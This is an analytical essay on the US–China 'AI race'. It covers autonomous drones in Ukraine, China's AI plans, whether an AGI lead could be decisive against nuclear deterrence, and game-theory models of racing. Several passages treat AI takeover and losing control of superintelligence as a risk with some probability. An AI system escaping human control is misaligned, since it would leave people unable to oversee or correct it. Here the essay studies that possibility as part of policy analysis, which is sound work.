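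In 2016, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked what the United States would do if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines turned out to make faster decisions, even if they were bad ones.

Scharre calls this a classic security dilemma and compares it to poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed gas partly because it feared French work on it, and gas increased suffering on both sides without giving either much advantage. He calls the contest an "arms race in speed", in the sense biologists use the term.

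Since the 1980s, warships have had automatic modes that shoot down incoming missiles when people would be too slow, although navies have rarely used them in war. In 2003 the Patriot air defence system, which can also work automatically, was involved in several attacks on friendly aircraft. Automation has gone much further in stock markets, where trading programs react to each other in milliseconds and prices have sometimes collapsed and recovered before anyone understood why. Regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but nobody has the power to halt a war that way. Scharre expects it to take decades before machines fight at that speed along a whole front.

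Software for choosing targets has already made some attacks much faster. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that an Israeli system called the Gospel helped produce about 100 targets a day in Gaza, where the army had previously found about 50 a year. In February 2026 the Pentagon's Maven Smart System helped American planners choose more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. At that rate, about one target every 86 seconds, it seems unlikely that a person looked carefully at each one unless many people shared the work.

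These cases show how much armies value speed, but they are weak evidence of a race for it. There is no sign that Hamas or Iran had a comparable system that the Israelis or Americans were trying to outpace. The software is also not an autonomous weapon, because it recommends targets and people order the strikes, even if they have little time to decide.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best test of the 2015 letter's prediction, because both armies use huge numbers of drones and have strong reasons to automate them. Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that tens of thousands of drones were on the front lines. In late 2025 most of them were still remotely controlled, and they did not cooperate with each other. He thinks cooperation would matter even more than autonomy, because a swarm could attack from several directions at once and adjust to the enemy's response.

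Ukrainian engineers added autonomy largely to overcome jamming. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. If the enemy jams the radio link as the drone approaches, the pilot loses control and the drone usually misses. Späth describes drones with an onboard camera and computer that lock on to a target, follow it if it moves, and hit it with no link to the pilot. More than 200 Ukrainian companies help make AI-powered drones, and the stated aim is to eventually equip every drone at the front with machine vision.

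A drone that locks on to a target is an autonomous weapon only if it selected the target itself. If the pilot picks out a tank and the drone flies the last stretch alone, a human has selected the target, as with older anti-tank missiles that home in after a soldier fires them. If the drone loses contact, then looks for a tank and attacks whichever one it finds, the drone has selected the target. The same hardware can do both. Ukraine says its drones attack only after a human confirms the strike. Späth thinks this may still be true but expects the army to stop requiring confirmation, because it takes time and a jammed drone cannot receive it. Jamming would be a problem even if neither side were in a hurry.

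Reports of robots doing more in combat do not always show that the robots acted autonomously. In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot that, according to Späth, detected and tracked its targets by itself. In April, the Ukrainian army captured a position using only uncrewed machines, but operators may have steered them remotely throughout.

Weapons that clearly meet the definition of autonomous weapons already exist. Israel's Harpy, from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it without human approval. China bought some in the 1990s. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish drones programmed to attack without a link to their operators, but it did not say whether the drones had killed anyone. The Harpy's task is narrow, since radars can be detected by their transmissions, but it was in use for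 about two decades before the 2015 letter without setting off a general race.

The evidence that each side is reacting to the other is much stronger for Russia and Ukraine than for the United States and China. Jamming led to drones that can finish an attack without an operator, and to drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones widely, and Ukraine copied them. This is very close to an arms race in the biological sense, but it falls outside Huntington's definition, which covers only peacetime. Calling it an arms race may also add little, since armies at war always try to counter each other's weapons.

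The 2015 letter correctly predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years and cheap. Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024, and Scharre reports that it largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet with explosive boats that cost a few tens of millions of dollars in total, far less than the value of any one of several warships they hit. He expects others to copy the method. But the weapons that have spread so far mostly have human pilots. The letter also anticipated that a major power would start the race, whereas in Ukraine the pressure towards autonomy came from radio jamming in a war between neighbours, one of which is not a major power.

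Drones may have made restraint easier in one respect. Scharre notes that soldiers at the front can hardly gather for an assault without a drone spotting them, which helps explain why the lines move so little. If this defensive advantage lasts, a country with many drones would have less reason to fear a surprise invasion and, by Jervis's reasoning, less reason to arm against one. However, it could still lose its ships and airfields to cheap long-range attacks.

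Other governments are buying drones partly because of what they have seen in Ukraine. The Pentagon's request, as quoted by GovCIO Media, cites the spread of cheap drones among "near-peer competitors, rogue states and non-state actors", and the Senate committee complains that American forces have been slow to learn from modern battlefields. Chinese officers have studied the same war. If the United States and China are mainly copying Ukraine and Russia, their stocks of drones would rise together even if neither were responding to the other. To distinguish this from an arms race, analysts would need to know whether one country's orders change after the other's do, but much information about Chinese orders is secret.

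## Is China racing the United States to general AI?

Americans who talk about an AI race with China may mean that the two countries are competing in AI, that both are trying to be first to build AGI, or that the first country to build it will dominate all others for good. Each claim needs different evidence, but people who say that the United States must win no matter what usually assume all three.

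### Competition in AI

The two governments are certainly competing. In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics writes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan. He notes that the planners write of "fierce international competition" and use military metaphors, and he finds this strikingly similar to Trump's AI Action Plan. The main difference is that the Trump administration mostly wants to remove obstacles for companies, while the Chinese government also organises the supply of chips, computing power and data.

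In October 2026 China set up a state company, National Data Group, to pool data and make it available across industries and regions. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said this should strengthen China's position in AI development and create new competitive advantages, according to *Китай создал государственную компанию для развития ИИ и управления национальными данными* (2026).

Countries compete in cars and ships without expecting one of them to win outright. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning in AI would look like. China could compete in AI without racing to AGI, so whether it is racing depends on what it is trying to achieve.

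### What Chinese planners want

China's most detailed AI policy is the AI+ initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025 in *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). Its numerical targets are for the adoption of new smart devices and AI agents, which the cabinet wants to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The initiative lists uses from crop breeding and factory design to housekeeping and elder care. Transformer points out that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. For basic research, the cabinet supports "multi-path technology exploration", which doesn't commit it to a single route to better AI. A related plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET, aims to put three to five general-purpose large models into deep use in industry.

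More than 30% of Chinese manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to official figures in 24 часа's *Китай публикува насоки за насърчаване на заетостта*. China's core AI industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan that year. If officials still define the industry the same way, it passed the 2017 plan's target for 2030 five years early. The government also wants every schoolchild to be AI-literate by 2030. Shanghai requires at least 30 hours of AI lessons a year in each grade, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Business Times, *Inside China’s drive to build an AI-native generation*.

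One goal in the Five-Year Plan is to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* gives the Chinese wording and complains that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

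Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina collection, thinks that the planners consider AGI worth researching but not urgent. The government's annual work report for 2026 doesn't mention it. "Explore" is also a weak verb in a plan that, as Chorzempa notes, repeatedly calls for officials to "accelerate" things. Still, the plan does mention AGI briefly. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, told officials to attach importance to AGI, and the goal has since moved from a meeting summary into a five-year plan. Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to race, expected China's leaders to recognize AGI's importance late, and the early stages of that might look roughly like this.

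Costigan and Transformer also argue that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, sounds more like "general-purpose AI" than like a machine that equals a person. This is weak evidence, because Chinese researchers with much larger ambitions use the same term. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has the term in its name, and its director, Zhu Songchun, argues that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world.

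Zhu's doubts about today's methods are more informative. He and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, do not think ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers thought the current approach was promising but probably inadequate, and did not believe AGI was imminent. A government with such advisers has little reason to stake everything on a race to AGI that some American companies expect to end within a few years.

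Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked how a technology can serve its economic, political and social goals five years from now. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, as did the state magazine Beijing Review in *A vision for AI development* (September 2026). However, Arcesati argues in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing treats AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. China's leaders can therefore believe that AI is enormously important without believing that a single invention will decide the competition.

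All this evidence is public. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also relied on what China says and does openly when it concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". China could run a secret project without changing its published plans, though the computing power would be harder to hide.

### Computing power, chips and money

A government determined to reach AGI first would probably concentrate its scarce advanced chips in one or two of its best laboratories, but Transformer finds no concerted move in China to do this.

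China does have a national programme to coordinate computing power, which can be mistaken for an effort to concentrate it. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina collection that the programme aims to send work to data centres with spare capacity. Local governments had rushed to build data centres, often without checking whether there was demand, and many state organisations run their own small ones. Schaefer attributes the drive for efficiency largely to American export controls, which make advanced chips more valuable.

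One part of the programme, the development of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, would be useful in a race to AGI. In 2025 the cabinet called for faster breakthroughs in these clusters, and the Five-Year Plan calls for exploring how to build them. A laboratory could use one to train a very large model, but the operator could also rent it out in small pieces to ordinary businesses, for which the planners want cheaper computing. Analysts would therefore learn more about whether China is racing from who gets to use the first clusters than from the decision to build them.

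The state also pays for Chinese chips. Charles Sun of Yale reports that the finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20% price advantage in government purchasing. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres with Chinese processors. Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips. All of this would help Chinese companies build AGI, but China would have good reason to do it anyway, because a country that has lost access to foreign chips also needs its own to run hospitals and factories.

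Bank lending is even harder to interpret. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who argued against the race with China in The Cairo Review, reports that some large banks aim to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30%. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan (about $500 billion) by the end of 2025, but that total covers technology of every kind, not only AI.

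Chinese companies provide the best evidence for a race. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI, as have the heads of Zhipu and Alibaba. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a beginning and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. These statements are much clearer than anything in the government's plans.

Chinese AI companies have much smaller budgets than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of its stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend an average of about $180 billion each in 2026, roughly ten times Alibaba's yearly rate, though the American figure also covers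 other building projects.

The Chinese government has neither told these companies to build AGI nor told them to stop. Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, points out that the Five-Year Plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach on state-funded projects. A Chinese company can therefore pursue AGI with subsidised electricity and chips while the government cares mainly about factories and schools. It is reasonable to say that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with help from the state, but this does not show that the state is trying to build it before the United States does. The American government's aims are also unclear, since some of Trump's advisers have rejected the idea that AGI is close.

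### How close are the models?

As of 10 March 2026, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) contrasts this success with the "remarkably subdued" tone on AI in China's Five-Year Plan.

By September, Xiaomi was citing scores of 44 to 46 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, SiliconANGLE reported. Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 that month. All three Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in a state newspaper, calls it the largest open model in the world.

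The gap of 12 points or more comes from different tests than the 2% gap that Stanford's AI Index found between the best American and Chinese models in early 2025, so comparing the two cannot show whether the American lead grew. Both figures also leave out anything that laboratories keep private.

Chinese models could stay close behind American ones without China racing to AGI, because it costs less to follow a competitor than to lead. The follower knows which methods work and can sometimes train its model on the leader's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours strict chip controls, so it benefits from the accusation. If the accusation is true, China's strong results depend partly on American research.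 It would be better evidence of a race to be first if Chinese laboratories regularly produced new methods before anyone else.

### Can anyone win for good?

Even if China and the United States were both racing to AGI, coming second might not matter much. The argument that it would matter begins with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think a century of technological progress in a decade seems likely if companies keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. A country that made this progress first might learn to find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to shoot down every missile fired at it. It could then dictate terms without fearing nuclear retaliation.

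In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Lawfare, 2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson reject the idea of an AI race. The space race had a clear moment of victory, when Americans landed on the Moon, but they argue that AI development has none, because the loser can keep going and catch up. In their view, a lead would become permanent only if the winner conquered its rival, destroyed the rival's ability to do AI research, or frightened it into lasting submission. They want politicians who mean this by "winning" to say so.

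This is a good answer to people who think launching the best chatbot would settle anything. It does not refute those who believe in a decisive strategic advantage, because they think the leader could disarm or overpower its rival. They still have to show that the lead would be large enough, and last long enough, to make that possible.

#### Leaks

Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would last. AI companies have repeatedly helped their competitors by going first. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but competitors now knew that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, four months later. Knowledge also flows from China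 to America. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

Arbel and Tokson accept that some technologies spread slowly. For decades, few countries have managed to copy stealth aircraft or the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest features on chips. They argue that copying such technologies takes factories, money and practical experience, while AI spreads more easily through papers, products and people who change jobs. But the most advanced AI chips are made with those ultraviolet machines, so part of the American lead in AI depends on a technology that has hardly spread.

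Most of their examples also involve something a company had published or sold. A company that used a powerful new model only for its own research would give competitors nothing to distil, and they might not even know the model existed. Arbel and Tokson reply that spies could steal such a model, since AI companies guard their secrets less well than governments guard nuclear ones. This is plausible, though a government that took the race seriously would improve security, as Aschenbrenner urged.

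#### How a lead grows or shrinks

How long a lead lasts also depends on whether self-improving AI would speed up or run into limits. Suppose that two laboratories start with the same capability and make the same progress, but one starts six months later. If each laboratory adds the same amount every month, equal to what it started with, the early one soon loses most of its relative advantage. If capability doubles every month, the advantage never shrinks:

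| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability relative to the follower's, equal monthly gains | The same, monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 times | 64 times |
| 12 | 1.9 times | 64 times |
| 24 | 1.3 times | 64 times |
| 60 | 1.1 times | 64 times |

Arbel and Tokson expect AI progress to be closer to steady, or slower. Technologies usually become harder to improve, and each further step in language models has needed many times more computing power. They also expect electricity and hardware to limit AI, which could favour China. They exaggerate China's advantage in electricity, writing that it added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. China added about 430 gigawatts, roughly a third of total US capacity but still far more than the United States added.

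The table also shows why people disagree about the value of a few months' lead. Even if both sides gain equally each month, the leader is briefly far ahead, and an aggressive government might try to use that advantage. But it would have to turn better software into weapons before the follower caught up, which would be hard because factories take time to build.

Arbel and Tokson accept that superintelligence could bring "potentially enormous" strategic advantages. They then shift to arguing that building it before anyone knows how to control it would be "collective suicide with extra steps". This is a reason not to race, but it does not show that the race is imaginary.

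#### Nuclear weapons

Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that even a very large lead in AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. His chapter appears in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the country with more people and factories usually had the advantage. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's. Without nuclear weapons it could not by itself hold off a determined great power, but with them it is fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of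 nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker.

AGI would change this only if it made possible a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. If it needed 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37%. A real attack could succeed despite some failures, but a single missed submarine could destroy several cities.

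The defender can also make the attack harder without having AGI. It can add decoys, disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks, and move its launchers by coin toss, which no computer could predict. Fearon relays a suggestion that missile submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because the other country could smuggle in a bomb. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Edward Geist, who wrote in 2016 that it was too late to stop the AI arms race, has come to a similar conclusion about first strikes, arguing that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be too hard for any computer.

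*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that people may be as bad at imagining what a superintelligence could do as gorillas would be at imagining how humans might defeat them. Few people could have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological weapons turned out to be possible. Fearon had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that if superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect anyone, and racing to get it would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. His argument is most convincing for systems somewhat more capable than people, and he admits that it would fail if AI could control minds.

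Fearon's argument also doesn't cover everything "winning" might include. He expects AGI to help armies capture territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital, and he worries that China would attack Taiwan if it developed AGI first. A country with AGI might also become far richer than everyone else and dominate countries without nuclear weapons. North Korea's bombs keep it from being conquered, but they have not made it rich or influential. If China or the United States ended up in that position, it would survive, but most people would say it had lost.

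The leaders of a country that is behind might not accept Fearon's argument. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that they could attack their rival's data centres if they feared, even mistakenly, losing their nuclear deterrent.

### Better names for the competition

Several researchers have suggested other names for the competition. Stefka Schmid and colleagues discussed "innovation race" as an alternative in *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025). In an innovation race, countries compete to invent valuable technologies first, but each invention is followed by another contest. Scharre's contest of adoption, which he applies to armed forces, could describe whole economies too. The country that makes the best use of AI would then do best, whoever invented it. Each description leads to different expectations:

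| | Race to AGI | Innovation race | Adoption competition | China so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official targets | Reaching AGI by a certain date | New models, chips and discoveries | Share of people and firms using AI | Mostly use, with some for research and chips |
| Computing power | Concentrated in the best laboratories | Spread among competing developers | Cheap and widely available | Pooled nationally, with large clusters under study |
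| Best models | Secret | Profitable for whoever made them | Easy for others to use | Often free to download |

The term "adoption competition" best fits the Chinese government's published policy. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing puts broad practical use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. "Innovation race" fits its chip policy, because the government wants Chinese companies to develop the technology they can no longer buy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing in efficiency, adoption and "physical integration", meaning the use of AI in robots and other machines.

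The phrase "race to AGI" fits the leading American companies much better. They name AGI as their goal, spend enormous sums on it and keep most of their best models closed. The phrase also fits what Liang and Wu say they want, though their companies can't yet afford such a race. The Trump officials who want the world to run on American technology are mostly describing a competition for adoption, even when they call it a race for dominance.

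These descriptions could become outdated. Chorzempa notes that the Five-Year Plan leaves Chinese laboratories such as Alibaba's free to stop publishing their models. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests some concern about secrecy. If the government also began giving most of the country's best chips to one laboratory and that laboratory stopped publishing its work, "race to AGI" would describe China much better than it does now.

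## Can talk of a race create one?

In late 2017, as "AI arms race" was starting to mean rivalry between great powers, two University of Cambridge researchers wrote about the danger of the phrase. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separated the risks of an actual race from those of the race narrative. An actual race could lead developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely. The narrative could do harm even if nobody was racing, partly because it could start a race.

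They wrote that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", because companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had just announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They still wanted AI researchers to look for other ways of describing the technology that would encourage countries to work together.

Some of the harm can occur without a foreign rival. Thilo Hagendorff, who drew on their paper in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), worried that people who believe in the race come to treat safety precautions as obstacles to remove. Abiri thinks the narrative also weakens diplomacy, because governments that fear falling behind will sign only vague statements of principle.

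The more serious charge is that talk of a race is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind who directs a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, made this charge in a collection of essays covered by Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She warned that leaders who believe they are in a "life-or-death race" will act accordingly. For the prophecy to come true, the talk has to change what one government does, and its rival has to respond.

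### How doubt could start a race

Suppose two countries each choose between holding back and racing. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. This is an assurance game, because each country prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone.

Let p be the probability that the other country will hold back. Holding back is worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Holding back is better only if 4p > 2 + p, which simplifies to p > 2/3.

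Now suppose that racing alone pays 5 instead of 3. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma:

| Chance that the other holds back | Value of holding back | Value of racing, assurance game | Value of racing, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 0% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

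In the assurance game, a government that is 80% sure its rival will hold back also holds back. If speeches and newspaper articles lower its confidence to 60%, it races, even though the rival has done nothing new. The rival sees this and races too, so each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4. The people who warned of a race then seem to have been right. Neither country can return to the better outcome alone, because a country that holds back while the other races gets nothing.

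In the prisoner's dilemma, the same talk changes nothing. Both countries were going to race anyway.

Talk can also affect what leaders think they would gain. If racing alone seems to be worth 3.5 instead of 3, a government has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If racing alone seems to be worth 4 or more, restraint is not the better choice however much the government trusts its rival. A politician who exaggerates the gains from racing alone can therefore start a race without mentioning what the rival is doing.

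Trust is also harder to maintain with more competitors. If one racer is enough to undo everyone else's restraint, a company with five rivals that decide independently would need to be about 92% sure that each will hold back to be two-thirds sure that they all will.

### Which game is it?

Many writers assume that competition to develop AI is a prisoner's dilemma. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), for example, describes racing as serving each country's or company's short-term interests but leaving humanity worse off, as in the nuclear arms race.

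Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, disputed the arms race comparison in a 2023 article for Time. In a classic arms race, a country can win by building more weapons than its rival. With AI, she argued, the winner may be the AI itself, so hurrying could be a mistake even for a selfish country. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Everyone could reach it by walking carefully, but one person starts running because he thinks Bob might run and would be less careful.

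Grace listed what the answer depends on, including how much a slower pace improves safety, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger grows when another competitor speeds up. She gave no values for these, so her article shows that the prisoner's dilemma is an assumption but does not show that it is false.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) answered the objection that companies and governments are clearly racing. She argued that people can race when it is not in their interest. If several cities are dragging wooden horses through their gates, and each horse may hold either treasure or enemy soldiers, seeing a neighbour's horse is not a good reason to bring in a bigger one.

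*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, turns the argument into a model. Two countries can each build superintelligence or not. If neither does, both get 0. If only one builds it and keeps control, that country gains some amount and the other loses the same amount. If both try, each is equally likely to build it first. The winner loses control with probability q, which is a disaster for both.

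Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and disaster is worth −9. If the rival holds back, racing gives a country a 1 − q chance of gaining 1. If the rival races, racing saves the country 1 − q on average, because it now wins half the time instead of always losing. The benefit of racing is thus 1 − q either way. The cost is 9q, but only if the rival would have held back, because otherwise the danger exists already. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p should therefore hold back too if

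9pq > 1 − q.

| Chance of losing control | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough |
| 12% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the danger is below 10% and an assurance game if it is above 10%. Just above 10%, a small loss of trust is enough to start a race, but at 50%, a government has to be almost certain that its rival will race before racing makes sense.

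The crossing point depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, so by their estimates the game could well be an assurance game. But one commenter on the post pointed out that winning is worth much more to somebody who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, because building it soon might let them live for centuries. In the model, a world without superintelligence also has a value of 0, although many people expect superintelligence to bring great benefits even to those who do not build it first.

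An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the opposite view. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other side getting it first even more, so each rationally ignores a risk that everybody shares. In the model, ignoring the risk is correct if the rival is certain to race, because the danger is then the same whatever the government does, but wrong if the rival might hold back. The Lowy argument assumes that the rival will race, which is what the race narrative claims, so it cannot show that the narrative is harmless.

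In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach a conclusion similar to Grace's, but they argue from the security dilemma rather than a payoff table. They argue that the United States and China could each lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of what they build, so both have a vital interest in not starting one. They think China is not clearly racing now but "may feel compelled to do so" if the American narrative of a race takes hold.

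They also quote a warning that officials could come to reason as some did in the Cold War, when "Better dead than Red" meant that losing to an enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. In the model, if a government considers losing to its rival as bad as a disaster (−9 instead of −1), the trust it needs at a 20% risk rises from 44% to 80%, even though neither the technology's danger nor the rival has changed. Aschenbrenner's claim that the free world's survival is at stake raises the trust needed in the same way for anyone who believes it.

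### The missile gap

The best-known historical precedent is the "missile gap", the false claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, which helped Kennedy win the presidency. In December 1957 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles within two or three years of deploying the first. In September 1961 they estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now think there were about four. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the scare by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

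Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. His administration learned soon after taking office that this was false, but still decided to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

This apparent self-fulfilling prophecy had causes besides the false belief in a missile gap. The United States had begun developing its missiles before the scare, and its air force wanted thousands of them regardless. Soviet leaders had a further reason to build after they backed down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The American build-up also continued after officials knew the gap was not real, so belief in the gap cannot fully explain it. The episode shows that disproving a claim about a rival does not automatically change policy.

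Rendall and his co-authors compare technology companies' lobbying about China to earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats.

### Testing the message on Americans

An experiment can separate the effect of talk of a race from the effect of actual rivalry, because the researchers decide who hears what. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included one in a 2019 survey of American opinion. The Future of Humanity Institute reports that the survey sampled 2,000 people, recruited through the polling company YouGov.

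In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, some participants read one of three versions of a short news article. One quoted a national security official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, one quoting Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work with China to avoid the dangers, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

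The nationalist article and the one that quoted Hawking had little effect. The article that quoted Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. On average, participants weakly supported both military investment and cooperation, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). Many evidently saw no conflict between the two policies.

These results are weak evidence against the claim that nationalist talk makes people want a race. They also suggest that a warning can make people want one less, but the evidence for that is thin, because only one of the two articles that warned of war changed opinions. That could be because of Musk, or because one of several results stood out by chance.

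The experiment also could not measure the effect of hearing about a race, because Zhang and Dafoe first told every participant that "Leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". They could only compare different messages about a race. Testing the narrative itself would require a group that read about AI in China without any mention of a race, and ideally a matching sample in China. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing stronger messages, such as opinion pieces and videos, but no well-known later experiment has compared people who were told about a race with people who were not.

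Psychologists have tested the effect of a name more directly, though not with AI. Stanford students played the same prisoner's dilemma for money, and about two-thirds cooperated when it was called the "Community Game", compared with about one-third when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Only the name differed, so it must have changed what the students expected of each other or how they thought they should behave. The effect on governments could be weaker, because they have more time, more advisers and much more at stake.

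### A remark in Shanghai

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. The plan's opening line describes a race for global dominance. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting complained that this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

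This account is the most direct evidence that American talk of a race affects Chinese debate. It comes from one unnamed person through two other people, and that person may have been losing an argument at home and wanted to blame American talk. It also does not show that any official changed a decision. But it describes a believable mechanism, in which American talk weakens the people advising China's leaders not to race, even if it does not persuade the leaders themselves.

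The same thing happens in the United States. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a panel with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", and the head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers calling for more regulation were falling for Chinese propaganda.

China publicly responded to the Action Plan by offering cooperation rather than declaring a race. Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025) reports that within days China published its own plan and Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. One analyst quoted in the article saw the start of "two camps". The Chinese plan cannot have been mainly a reaction, because governments do not write such documents in three days. Offering cooperation to other countries can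 also be a way to compete with the United States for their support.

### Rivalry, chips and other causes

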